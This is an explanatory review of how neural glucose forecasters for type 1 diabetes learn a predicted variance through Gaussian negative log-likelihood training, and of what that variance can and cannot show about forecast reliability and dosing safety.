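# Predicted variance as a measure of confidence in neural glucose forecasts, and its limits

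## Glucose forecasts and what a confidence figure adds

Glucose forecasting predicts a person's glucose level a short time ahead from recent sensor readings, and often from records of insulin and food. Most of the research concerns type 1 diabetes. Forecasting programs usually output one number, such as 95 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) half an hour from now. Some neural networks (programs that learn a prediction rule from examples) also output a variance, which describes how far the actual reading is likely to fall from the forecast. Their developers offer this predicted variance as a measure of the model's confidence, and some pass it to software that chooses insulin doses.

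### Type 1 diabetes and the glucose sensor

In type 1 diabetes the immune system destroys the cells of the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that lets body tissues absorb glucose from the blood. People with the condition have to supply insulin themselves, by injection or through a wearable pump. Vettoretti, Cappon and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, describe the standard treatment. A basal dose holds glucose steady overnight and between meals. A bolus, taken all at once, covers a meal or brings down a high reading. Patients work out the bolus with a short formula:

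$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR} + \frac{\text{current glucose} - \text{target}}{CF} - \text{insulin still active}$$

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is the fall in glucose that one unit produces. Take someone with a glucose of 180 mg/dL and a target of 110, who is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate and has 1 unit still active from earlier. With a CR of 10 and a CF of 35, the dose is 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. The formula has no term for how glucose is changing, so the dose is 7 units whether glucose is rising or falling fast.

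Too little insulin leads to hyperglycaemia, a glucose above 180 mg/dL, which over years damages the kidneys, eyes, nerves and blood vessels. Too much leads to hypoglycaemia, a glucose below 70 mg/dL, which can progress quickly to seizure, coma or death. The lower threshold is the level at which people without diabetes begin an adrenaline response to falling glucose, according to *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024). Below 54 mg/dL the brain starts to show the effects of a glucose shortage, and the person needs treatment at once. At 70 or below, the committee recommends eating fast-acting carbohydrate, 15 g for most people, and measuring again after 15 minutes. Its goal for many adults is to spend more than 70% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL and less than 4% below 70. The limit on lows is much tighter because they do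 harm sooner, so a forecast error of a given size matters more near 70 than near 150.

Most of the data for forecasting come from continuous glucose monitors (CGMs). In a CGM, a small electrode under the skin of the arm or abdomen produces a current that depends on the glucose in the fluid between cells. The device converts that current into a glucose estimate every one to five minutes and sounds an alert when the estimate crosses a preset threshold. The American Diabetes Association (2025) now recommends a CGM from the onset of diabetes for anyone who could benefit from one.

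A CGM reading is itself an estimate. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* reports that newer sensors have a typical relative error below 10%, which allowed patients to dose insulin without a confirming fingerstick. The United States regulator's criteria for such sensors still permit sizeable errors. According to Torimoto and Okada (2026) in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, at least 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL must be within 15 mg/dL of a reference measurement, and at least 70% of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL must be within 15%. They warn that an error of only 15 to 20 mg/dL can lead to unnecessary eating, an excessive dose or a missed low. Forecasting studies on patient data generally score each forecast against a later sensor reading, so the target includes the sensor's error.

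### Why forecast 30 or 60 minutes ahead

An alert at 70 mg/dL sounds when glucose is already low. Carbohydrate takes some minutes to act, and injected insulin can't be removed. Advance notice lets a person eat before glucose gets low, and lets an automated insulin delivery system, a pump that adjusts its dosing from CGM readings, reduce insulin in time.

CGMs already display an arrow for the current trend, but it is a weak substitute for a forecast. In *Prediction Quality of Glucose Trend Indicators*, a study of 20 adults wearing two older sensor systems, the arrow matched the glucose change over the next half hour in 60.9% of cases for one system and 56.9% for the other.

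A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the moment it predicts. De Bois, Ammi and El Yacoubi (2020) tested horizons of 30, 60 and 120 minutes in *GLYFE*, an early benchmark of forecasting methods. They saw no value for patients in longer horizons, because too many meals, doses and other events can intervene. Thirty minutes is the most common choice, partly because insulin-delivery algorithms work on about that timescale. But glucose generally peaks one to two hours after a person starts eating, so a 30-minute forecast made at the start of a meal ends before the peak.

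### How researchers score a single-number forecast

The standard score is the root-mean-squared error (RMSE). Call the gap between the actual and the predicted reading *e*. Over *n* forecasts, with gaps *e*₁ to *e*ₙ,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_n^2}{n}}$$

RMSE is in mg/dL, and it gives large misses extra weight because it squares each error. Very different sets of forecasts can have the same RMSE. Four forecasts that each miss by 10 mg/dL have an RMSE of 10 mg/dL, and so do three perfect forecasts and one that misses by 20.

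An RMSE means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline repeats the last reading as the forecast for every horizon. Glucose usually changes slowly, so this is hard to beat by much. In *MetaboNet-Bench*, Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on pooled public data from people with type 1 diabetes who use insulin pumps. The best performer was their own GluForecast, a transformer neural network that uses glucose, insulin and carbohydrate records. Its RMSE was about a quarter lower than the baseline's at 30 minutes and about a fifth lower at 60.

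RMSE treats a miss of 25 mg/dL the same at any glucose level, though reading 65 as 90 is dangerous and reading 215 as 240 is mostly harmless. Error grids account for this difference by plotting estimated against true glucose on a chart that clinicians have divided into zones by the harm a mistake could cause. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes the zones of the 1987 Clarke grid. Zone A holds estimates within 20% of the true value, and zone B holds larger errors that would not lead to wrong treatment. Errors in zone C would prompt unnecessary treatment. In zone D, the estimate places a true high or low in the healthy range, and in zone E it shows a high for a low or a low for a high. *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*, by Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues, presents a more recent grid that draws on 89 experts and also has five risk zones, from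 A to E. These grids were made for measuring devices, but forecasting researchers use them with the predicted value in place of the measurement.

Jeffries and colleagues used the Diabetes Technology Society grid alongside RMSE:

| Method | RMSE, 30 min | RMSE, 60 min | Zone A, 30 min | Zones C–E, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 26.3 mg/dL | 41.5 mg/dL | 80.8% | 1.37% |
| Extend the slope of the past 15 minutes | 30.6 mg/dL | 60.9 mg/dL | 77.0% | 2.59% |
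| GluForecast | 20.0 mg/dL | 33.2 mg/dL | 87.7% | 0.53% |

Simply repeating the last reading puts four in five results in zone A, so a forecaster's zone A share is informative only when compared with this baseline. The share also depends on which error grid is used. *Accuracy of Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitors in Critically Ill Patients* scored one set of sensor readings on four grids, and the share in zone A ranged from 24.1% to 48.9%.

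Both kinds of score are averages over many moments, most of them uneventful. When Jeffries and colleagues split the errors by glucose level, they found larger ones in the low and high ranges. The ranking of methods also changed. At 30 minutes, extending the recent slope gave the worst RMSE overall but the best in the lowest range. Forecasts were also much less accurate for people under 20. An RMSE of 20 mg/dL is therefore a poor guide to the error a particular teenager should expect after a given bolus.

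### The same forecast with two different spreads

Suppose the forecast for half an hour from now is 95 mg/dL. If the likely error is about 8 mg/dL, the person can carry on. If the same forecast has a likely error of about 25 mg/dL, a low is a real possibility, and someone about to drive or go to sleep has reason to measure again soon or eat something.

A forecaster can express the difference with a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve defined by its mean and standard deviation. The mean sets the curve's centre, here 95, and the standard deviation, written σ, sets its width. The variance is σ squared. If the curve is right, the reading will land within one σ of the mean about 68% of the time and within 1.96 σ about 95% of the time. The area under the curve below 70 mg/dL gives the probability of a low.

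| Forecast of 95 mg/dL | σ = 8 | σ = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 68% band | 87 to 103 | 70 to 120 |
| 95% band | 79 to 111 | 46 to 144 |
| Chance of a reading below 70 | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 6 |
| Chance of a reading below 54 | negligible | about 1 in 20 |

A developer could get a spread without any special network by attaching the overall RMSE to every forecast. With σ fixed at 20, every forecast of 95 carries an 11% chance of a low, whether the person has slept with steady glucose for three hours or took a large bolus ten minutes ago. A network that predicts variance instead computes a new σ from the inputs for each forecast. It learns to do this from a training score that rewards bell curves that are high at the glucose value that actually occurred. If this works, the sleeper gets a σ of 8 and the person with the recent bolus gets a σ of 25. The probabilities in the table are all calculated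 from σ, so they depend on the network getting it right. If σ is half what it should be, the chance of a low looks far too small.

### Three things "confidence" can mean

People who call a forecast confident may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One way to trust a glucose model is to trust its average accuracy, meaning that its errors are small overall. RMSE and error grids provide evidence of this without a predicted variance. Someone can trust a model in this sense and still not know whether the current forecast is a good one.

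The predicted standard deviation, σ, is meant to show how reliable a particular forecast is, so it may be 8 on one occasion and 25 on the next. Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, tested several networks with uncertainty outputs and found that the best of them, a transformer, gave uncertainties that correlated significantly with its errors. This is evidence that σ can help distinguish more reliable forecasts from less reliable ones. The correlation doesn't show whether σ is the right size, because halving every σ would leave the correlation unchanged but shrink the 95% band around a forecast of 95 with a σ of 8 from 79–111 to 87–103. Tan and McBeth also reported better calibration for that network, meaning closer agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which bears more directly on whether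 σ is the right size. A single outcome isn't enough to check calibration. For example, a reading of 72 is unremarkable after a forecast of 95 with a σ of 25. A test has to count how often readings fall inside the stated bands over many forecasts.

The remaining claim, that acting on the forecast is safe, goes well beyond the forecast because the action changes what happens next. In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) tested whether forecasters could predict the effect of changing insulin, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US regulator accepts for some preclinical work. They ran pairs of episodes with the same virtual patient, history and meals but different insulin, and compared the simulated change in glucose with the change each forecaster predicted. When background insulin changed, several forecasters got the direction wrong in more than 90% of cases. Namazi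 and Shakeri point to the training records as a likely cause. Automated pumps deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a network trained on their records can learn that more insulin goes with higher glucose.

Such a network may forecast well as long as the pump behaves as usual. One design in the study, DLinear, processes glucose separately from insulin, so its glucose forecast is the same whether the pump stops background delivery or quadruples it. Trained on patients from a clinical trial, the same design still beat the last-reading baseline at 60 minutes, with an RMSE of 23.1 mg/dL against 27.9. A forecast with a small σ can still be badly wrong about the effect of an extra unit of insulin, because the narrow spread may correctly reflect how regular the usual course of events is.

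Even if a forecast gets the response to insulin right, safety depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A 1-in-20 chance of falling below 54 mg/dL may be unacceptable to someone who lives alone and no longer feels lows coming, while an unneeded snack usually causes nothing worse than a somewhat high reading. The predicted variance doesn't account for the response to insulin or the harm from each mistake.

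*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a network that predicts the mean and variance of glucose for proposed insulin doses, and it presents these "calibrated uncertainty estimates" as the foundation of a safety filter for an automated insulin controller. That design depends on the variance being right for each forecast and on the forecasts staying right when the controller changes the dose. Does a predicted variance support a claim about average accuracy, the reliability of an individual forecast, or the safety of acting on that forecast?

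## How a network learns to output a mean and a variance

The conclusions σ can support depend on how the network learns it. The training data contain no variances. Each example pairs a series of past readings with a single reading taken 30 or 60 minutes later. From tens of thousands of these pairs, the network has to learn both the average value to expect for the later reading and how much the actual reading tends to differ from it.

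A neural network turns input readings into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a program runs examples through the network and compares the outputs with the actual readings to compute a penalty, called the loss. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Networks that output a single forecast usually train on the squared error. To get a variance as well, developers add a second output to the final layer and use a loss that depends on both outputs. This kind of final layer is called a Gaussian output head.

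The method dates from 1994, when *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend) added a variance output to an ordinary network and derived the loss for training it. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) presented a more general version that combines several bell curves, each with its own mean and variance. A Gaussian output head uses only one curve. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) still describes the Gaussian head as the standard approach, but notes that training the mean and variance together can be unstable.

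### From the bell curve to the loss

For a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the height of the bell curve at a reading *y* is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The curve's height is the probability density. The fraction in front gives the height at the centre. It shrinks as σ grows, because the area under the curve must stay at 1, so a wider curve has to be lower. The exponential factor equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 on either side.

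Training looks for the weights that give the highest density to the readings that actually occurred, a principle that statisticians call maximum likelihood. If the examples are independent, their joint density is the product of the separate densities. A product of thousands of small numbers is awkward to compute, so developers take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that lower is better. For one example the result is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL):

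$$\text{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Glucose forecasts made five minutes apart are not independent, so the sum isn't strictly the likelihood of a whole glucose record. It still works as an average score for individual forecasts.

The two terms push σ in opposite directions. The error term, on the right, is the squared error divided by 2σ², so it shrinks as σ grows. With that term alone, the network could drive the loss towards zero by making every σ enormous. The width term, on the left, prevents this by rising with σ. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the width term goes to infinity as the variance does, and that the error term goes to infinity as the variance approaches zero, provided the error is not zero.

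Suppose the forecast is 120 mg/dL and the reading turns out to be 150, a miss of 30.

| σ | Width term | Error term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg/dL | 3.63 | 2.00 | 5.63 |
| 30 mg/dL | 4.32 | 0.50 | 4.82 |
| 60 mg/dL | 5.01 | 0.13 | 5.14 |

A σ of 15 gives the highest loss because the reading is two standard deviations from the mean. With a σ of 60, the reading is only half a standard deviation away, but the distribution is so wide that its density at 150 is low. If the reading had been 125, the losses would have been 3.68, 4.33 and 5.02, with the smallest σ giving the lowest loss.

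If a developer fixes σ at one value for all forecasts, the width term is constant and training minimises only the squared error. Bishop derived ordinary squared-error training as this special case.

### A density is not a probability

With a σ of 30 mg/dL, the curve peaks at a density of about 0.013 per mg/dL. Probability is the area under the curve, not its height. At 150 in the example above, the density is about 0.008 per mg/dL, so the chance of a reading within half a mg/dL of 150 is roughly 0.8%.

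A density can also exceed 1. Developers often divide glucose readings by 100 before training, since networks learn more easily from numbers near 1. A σ of 15 mg/dL then becomes 0.15, and the curve peaks at about 2.7. The forecast hasn't changed, but every loss drops by log 100, or about 4.61. The three losses in the table become 1.02, 0.21 and 0.53, and a good forecast can have a negative loss. The Gaussian loss in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, also leaves out the constant ½ log(2π), about 0.92, unless the user asks for it. Omitting the constant doesn't affect training, but NLL values from two glucose studies are comparable only if the units, constants and test data match.

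Tena, Garnica and colleagues (2021) confuse density with probability in *A Critical Review of the State-of-the-Art on Deep Neural Networks*, which compares ten glucose networks, one of them with a Gaussian output head. They explain that network's loss by stating that the density equals 1, and the loss therefore 0, whenever the reading lands exactly on the mean. The density there is actually 1/√(2πσ²), which depends on σ. If it were always 1, widening the curve would carry no penalty and the best σ would be infinite. The loss formula they list is correct, so the error is in the explanation.

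### How the variance is learned without labels

For a single outcome, the σ with the lowest loss equals the size of the miss, which is 30 in the example. The network has to output σ before the reading arrives, so it can't match σ to that miss, but it can learn how large the misses tend to be after similar inputs.

Take four occasions on which the recent glucose trace looked much the same and the network forecast 120 each time. The readings were 145, 115, 105 and 115, so the misses were +25, −5, −15 and −5. Write MSE for their mean squared error, which is (625 + 25 + 225 + 25)/4 = 225. If the network gives all four forecasts the same σ, the average loss is

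$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\text{MSE}}{2\sigma^2}$$

To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to σ² and set the result to zero:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\text{MSE}}{2\sigma^4} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma^2 = \text{MSE}$$

The average loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the mean squared error, here 225, which gives a σ of 15 mg/dL. The loss is 4.13 at that value, compared with 4.93 for a σ of 7.5 and 4.45 for a σ of 30.

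Bishop proved this result for one variance shared across all the data. Nix and Weigend showed that when the variance is a network output, the weight changes for that output are the same as if a separate network were learning to predict the squared errors. They wrote that the likelihood "invents" a target for the variance. Valdenegro-Toro makes the same point in current terms, saying that the label (the actual reading) directly supervises the mean, while the variance has no direct supervision and is learned only through the loss.

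The training data can't include the true variance, because each moment in a patient's life happens only once. The predicted variance is instead the network's estimate of its own squared error on training examples that resemble the current input. No two hour-long glucose traces are identical, so the network's weights determine which ones count as similar. If the network treats a quiet evening and the first minutes of a meal as alike, it predicts the same σ for both, somewhere between the two correct values.

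Nix and Weigend tested whether the predicted σ was the right size. They first generated artificial data with known noise at every point, trained the network on 1,000 examples and evaluated it on 100,000 more. Of the new outcomes, 67.0% fell within one predicted σ of the mean and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% of an exact normal distribution. The correlation between the predicted σ and the size of the actual error was 0.55. Using the true σ would have raised it only to 0.58, because even a perfect σ gives the typical size of an error, and individual errors vary randomly.

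The other test used measurements of a laser's intensity, with 975 training examples. On the training data, 69.4% of the values fell within one σ of the predicted mean and 94.9% within two. On about 24,000 new points, those shares dropped to 63.1% and 88.0%. The predicted variance matched the network's errors on the training data, but the errors on new data were larger. A σ learned from a patient's past readings can likewise be too small for new ones.

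### Keeping σ positive

The last step of a network can produce any number, but a variance can't be negative. The loss also includes the logarithm of the variance, which is defined only for positive numbers. Developers therefore pass the raw output, *z*, through a function that returns only positive values.

Nix and Weigend used an exponential for the variance, σ² = *e*ᶻ, and Bishop used one for the standard deviation, σ = *e*ᶻ. In Bishop's version, adding 0.69 to *z* doubles σ, whether from 5 to 10 mg/dL or from 20 to 40, because a given change in *z* always multiplies σ by the same factor. Bishop also valued the exponential because it helps keep σ from collapsing to zero.

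The exponential grows so fast that a raw output *z* of 10 gives a σ of about 22,000, and a large enough *z* gives a number too big for the computer to store. A common alternative is the softplus function, log(1 + *e*ᶻ), which nearly equals the exponential when *z* is well below zero and nearly equals *z* when it is well above zero. With softplus, a raw output of 10 gives a σ of almost exactly 10. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) describes softplus as a numerically stable substitute for the exponential. According to *SNAP-UQ* (2025), softplus also damps the weight changes when *z* is very negative, which lowers the risk of unstable training as the variance nears zero.

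Many programs also set a floor on the variance. If the predicted mean exactly equals the actual reading, the error term is zero and the loss falls without limit as σ shrinks. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) adds 0.001 to a softplus output to prevent this, and PyTorch's loss treats any variance below one millionth as one millionth. With glucose in units of 100 mg/dL, both floors correspond to a σ of 0.1 mg/dL, far finer than any CGM can measure. They prevent numerical problems but don't ensure that σ is realistic. For the laser data, Nix and Weigend based their floor on the instrument's rounding. It rounded to whole numbers, so an error estimate below 0.5 was meaningless, and they set the minimum variance at 0.25.

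### The first glucose versions

In Gothenburg, research on this method began with a master's thesis and led to a journal paper. The thesis, *Blood Glucose Prediction for Type 1 Diabetes using Machine Learning* (Meijner and Persson, 2017), used data from four people with insulin pumps and glucose sensors. Most of the sensors recorded a value every 15 minutes. Meijner and Persson trained long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. Learned gates control how much of that memory the network keeps at each step.

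Meijner and Persson compared two LSTM designs that differed only in their output and loss. One produced a single forecast and was trained on squared error. The other produced a mean and a variance and was trained on the negative log-likelihood (NLL). They trained each model on 14 days of data, used the next three days to decide when to stop training, and tested on the day after. They repeated this, moving all three periods forward by a day each time, until they had seven test days per patient.

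Adding the variance output did not reduce accuracy. With glucose readings as the only input, the network with a variance output had an RMSE of 1.00 mmol/L (about 18 mg/dL) at 30 minutes, against 1.02 for the squared-error network. At 60 minutes the figures were 1.81 and 1.89. Meijner and Persson thought the 30-minute difference might be due to chance in training but took the 60-minute difference more seriously. Nix and Weigend had seen a similar gain, which they attributed to the loss giving less weight to noisy examples. *Halo* (2026) also reports that learning a spread can improve the point forecast. But support vector regression, an older and simpler method, did as well as the variance network at 30 minutes and nearly as well at 60.

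The thesis also reports coverage, the share of readings that fell inside a stated band. At 30 minutes, about 80% of readings were within one σ of the forecast, averaged over all test days and patients. A normal distribution would give 68%, so if the errors were normal, σ was about 28% too large.

But a σ that matches the mean squared error can produce the same excess. Suppose nine forecasts miss by 5 mg/dL and a tenth misses by 45. The mean squared error is 225, so training pushes σ towards 15. Then 90% of the readings fall within one σ, and the tenth is three σ out. Something like this may have happened in the thesis. Meijner and Persson observed that σ barely fluctuated on a day with hard-to-predict swings, and that some narrow forecasts missed on another difficult day. A band of nearly constant width will be too wide on quiet nights and too narrow during swings, and an average of 80% doesn't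 reveal either problem.

In 2018 Meijner and Persson joined Martinsson, Schliep and others on a workshop paper, *Automatic blood glucose prediction with confidence using recurrent neural networks*. They trained a separate network for each of six patients, using 30 minutes of glucose history and 128 LSTM units. Training with the NLL again gave an RMSE comparable to training with squared error. Their plots showed a larger variance for patient 591, whose RMSE was 24.6 mg/dL, than for patient 570, whose RMSE was 16.3 mg/dL. This comparison between patients doesn't show whether the variance can tell a wearer which of their own forecasts to doubt. They also found hypoglycaemia particularly difficult to predict.

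Both early versions took the variance directly from a linear output, and nothing in their published equations keeps it above zero. When Tena and colleagues rebuilt the thesis network, they used an exponential linear unit for the variance, which, as they define it, can also return negative values.

### The OhioT1DM data and the 2019 model

The workshop paper and its successor used OhioT1DM, which *Data-driven blood glucose level prediction in type 1 diabetes* identifies as the most frequently used public clinical dataset in the field. The 2018 release contains eight weeks of records from each of six people with type 1 diabetes, four women and two men aged 40 to 60. A 2020 release added six more people. All wore Medtronic insulin pumps and Enlite glucose sensors, according to *Artificial Pancreas*, a review of meal-detection methods. They also wore a fitness band and logged meals, exercise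 and other events in a phone app. Researchers were still using the data in 2026, as in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*.

The sensor took a reading every five minutes, so the 2018 release has about 69,000 training readings and 16,000 test readings from only six people. *Predicting Blood Glucose Levels with Organic Neuromorphic Micro‐Networks* describes the test set as the last ten days of each person's record. A network tested this way has already trained on earlier data from the same patients, so its score doesn't show how well it would predict glucose for someone new.

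Martinsson, Schliep and colleagues (2019), in *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the six separate networks with one trained on data from all six patients, which gave better results. The network's only input is the past hour of CGM readings, 12 numbers. An LSTM layer with 256 units processes them in order. Its result passes through two ordinary layers, with 512 and 256 units, to the output head, which has a linear output for μ and an exponential one for σ. Separate versions of the network forecast 30 and 60 minutes ahead.

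The group chose the settings by trying five LSTM sizes and four lengths of history, with 30 random starts for each combination, and comparing the RMSE on held-out parts of the training data. They then trained the final network from 100 random starts and averaged the test scores, so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky start. Their baseline forecast repeated the last reading.

| | Network, 30 min | Last reading, 30 min | Network, 60 min | Last reading, 60 min |
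|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 570 (lowest RMSE) | 15.96 | 18.81 | 28.47 | 31.58 |
| Patient 575 (highest RMSE) | 21.68 | 25.45 | 33.82 | 39.16 |
| Mean of six patients | 18.87 | 22.43 | 31.40 | 36.39 |

All figures are RMSEs in mg/dL. The network's mean error is 16% lower than the baseline's at 30 minutes and 14% lower at 60 minutes. Different random starts changed a patient's 30-minute RMSE by only a few tenths of a mg/dL. Other groups using meal and insulin records had reported similar 30-minute errors on the same data, but test procedures differed, so the results can't be ranked exactly.

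Martinsson and colleagues also scored the forecasts on the surveillance error grid, which assigns each pair of predicted and actual values a clinical risk from 0 to 4. The mean risk at 30 minutes was 0.186, compared with 0.229 for the baseline. Patient 591 had the highest risk, although patient 575 had the highest RMSE. Of the network's two outputs, all of these scores use only the mean, μ.

### Two tests on artificial signals

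Martinsson and colleagues used a synthetic square wave to test what kinds of uncertainty σ could express. The wave stays at −1 for 20 time steps, jumps to 1 for 20 steps, and then jumps back. When the network was trained on the clean signal, it predicted the wave so closely that the forecast covered the true line in the plot.

Martinsson and colleagues then added normally distributed measurement noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to every value, and the network learned a wider band. They interpret this as evidence that the model assigns more uncertainty when a CGM gives noisier readings. The test doesn't fully support this, because the noise had the same spread throughout and a network that had learned one fixed σ of about 0.3 would have passed. Showing that σ responds to a failing sensor would require a signal with both quiet and noisy stretches, and a σ that rose in the noisy ones.

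The other test left the values clean and varied the timing. Each level lasted 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so the input showed how long the current level had lasted but not exactly when it would end. From this input alone, the network predicted a higher σ near the jumps, as the loss should make it do. If the signal is now at 1 and has a 5% chance of being at −1 at the forecast time, the variance of the outcome is 0.19 and the correct σ is about 0.44. At a 50% chance, the correct σ is 1.

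That is the more useful result, because it shows a σ that changes with the input for a good reason. It also shows that the method needs inputs that indicate when a change is near. In the square wave, the longer a level has lasted, the nearer the jump must be. A glucose trace may contain no such sign before a meal, and this network receives no clock time or meal record that could make up for it. Martinsson and colleagues present the results of both tests only as plots, with no numerical measure of how close the learned σ came to the correct value, although they could have calculated one for either signal.

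### What the patient tests left out

The 2019 paper says it demonstrates three things, including that the model can quantify its uncertainty to "alert users to the need for extra caution or additional input". A year earlier, the workshop paper had presented nearly the same sentence as a hypothesis. The new evidence on uncertainty was the square-wave tests and plots of σ for patients 570 and 575, each covering eight hours from an arbitrary starting time.

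Martinsson and colleagues don't report coverage or any other measure of calibration for σ on any patient. They don't count how often a large σ came before a large error. Testing the claim about caution would require choosing a value of σ that triggers a warning, then counting the large errors it catches, the large errors it misses and the needless warnings. The 80% coverage in the thesis comes from a different network, trained on other patients with other sensors, so it doesn't apply to this one.

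The group also chose its settings by RMSE, which measures only the error in μ, so it would have rejected a network with a more accurate σ and a marginally worse μ. The 100 random starts show that μ is stable from one training run to the next, but the paper has no matching result for σ. Two runs with the same RMSE could give a patient quite different bands.

The group also excluded about 10% of the test readings because of gaps in the sensor record. To score a 30-minute forecast, they required 90 minutes of unbroken readings, covering the hour of history and the half hour up to the target. Excluding readings rather than filling the gaps with invented values is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it means the network can't make a forecast for at least an hour after every interruption. When the gap fell in the half hour after the forecast, a working device would have shown the patient a mean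 and a σ that the group never checked. If sensors tend to drop out when they are also reading badly, the skipped forecasts may have been worse than average.

Later studies, including Tan and McBeth's, examined calibration on patient data, but others still omit it. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* describes an insulin controller that relies on a forecaster trained with the same Gaussian loss. The paper reports how long the controller kept simulated patients in range, but doesn't report coverage for the forecaster's σ. The safety filter bases its margins on the sizes of past forecast errors.

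## Which sources of error the predicted variance includes

The network learns σ from the differences between its training forecasts and the training readings, so σ can include only errors that show up in those differences. Errors from unexpected meals show up there, but the error of a sensor that reads too low all week does not.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers divide forecast uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the unpredictability of the outcome given the inputs the model receives. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which more or better training data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", just as for a coin. They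 could resolve their epistemic uncertainty about the word with a dictionary, but they have no comparable way to resolve the aleatoric uncertainty of the toss in advance.

A glucose forecast predicts a later reading *y* from inputs *x*. Even a perfect model could output only the distribution of *y* given *x*, and the variance of that distribution is the aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic uncertainty comes from the difference between the perfect model and the trained one. Part of that difference arises because the network's design can't represent the perfect rule, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call model uncertainty. The rest arises because training on limited data produced a worse rule than the design allows, which they call approximation uncertainty. More data reduce approximation uncertainty. Model uncertainty is so hard to measure that most methods assume there is none.

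Aleatoric uncertainty, which many papers call irreducible, is irreducible only while the model's inputs stay the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra input can separate outcomes that overlapped without it, and conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not "absolute notions". The extra input also raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, write that collecting more data cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and their poster for the same work adds that a more precise sensor can. The two statements are compatible. For example, a meal log might reveal when someone is about to eat, even though another year of CGM readings won't.

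### What one network can learn from its own errors

For a given input, the expected squared miss has two parts:

$$E[(y-\mu)^2 \mid x] = \text{Var}(y \mid x) + \big(E[y \mid x]-\mu\big)^2$$

A learned σ can include some of the model's own error. NLL training pushes σ² towards the sum of the aleatoric variance and the squared error in the network's mean, as measured on the training data. If, for a given type of input, readings vary with a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL and the forecast is consistently 9 mg/dL too high, σ² moves towards 144 + 81 = 225, which gives a σ of 15 mg/dL.

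The predicted variance includes error in the predicted mean, μ, only where the training data expose it, and errors on new data can be larger, as in Nix and Weigend's laser test. The loss also has no term for how much μ would change with different patients or different random starting weights. Training produces a single value for each weight, which is why Kendall and Gal state that this approach does not capture epistemic uncertainty.

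They measured the difference on networks that estimate distance from photographs. Each network output a variance, and a separate method, Monte Carlo dropout (described below), estimated the epistemic variance.

| Training images | Test images | Predicted (aleatoric) variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the Make3D dataset | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
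| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| All of Make3D | Indoor scenes from another dataset | 0.461 | 4.87 |

On the unfamiliar scenes, the epistemic variance rose by three quarters, while the predicted variance fell slightly. Kendall and Gal trained these image networks with a Laplace loss, so the numbers don't carry over to glucose forecasts. The reason for them still applies, because a Gaussian loss is also computed only from training examples.

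### An unannounced meal

Take a person who has a 10% chance of having just started to eat. Without a meal, the reading an hour from now has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL around the forecast, and a meal would raise it by 50. For a model that receives only CGM readings, the correct variance is

$$10^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 50^2 = 325$$

which gives a σ of 18. A model that receives a complete meal log needs a σ of only 10, because the log shows whether the 50 mg/dL rise is coming. If the person logs half of their meals, an empty log still leaves about a 5% chance of a meal, and the correct σ is 15. The same meal is noise to the CGM-only model and information to the model with a log.

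σ should be large when the user might eat without warning, and training increases it because unannounced meals in the training data caused large errors, which raised the loss for narrow forecasts. But the network can't limit this increase to mealtimes unless its inputs suggest that a meal is near. Before eating, the user would see a fairly level forecast with a moderate σ. Once the sensor registered the rise in glucose, the forecast would climb, and σ would probably grow because meals vary in size.

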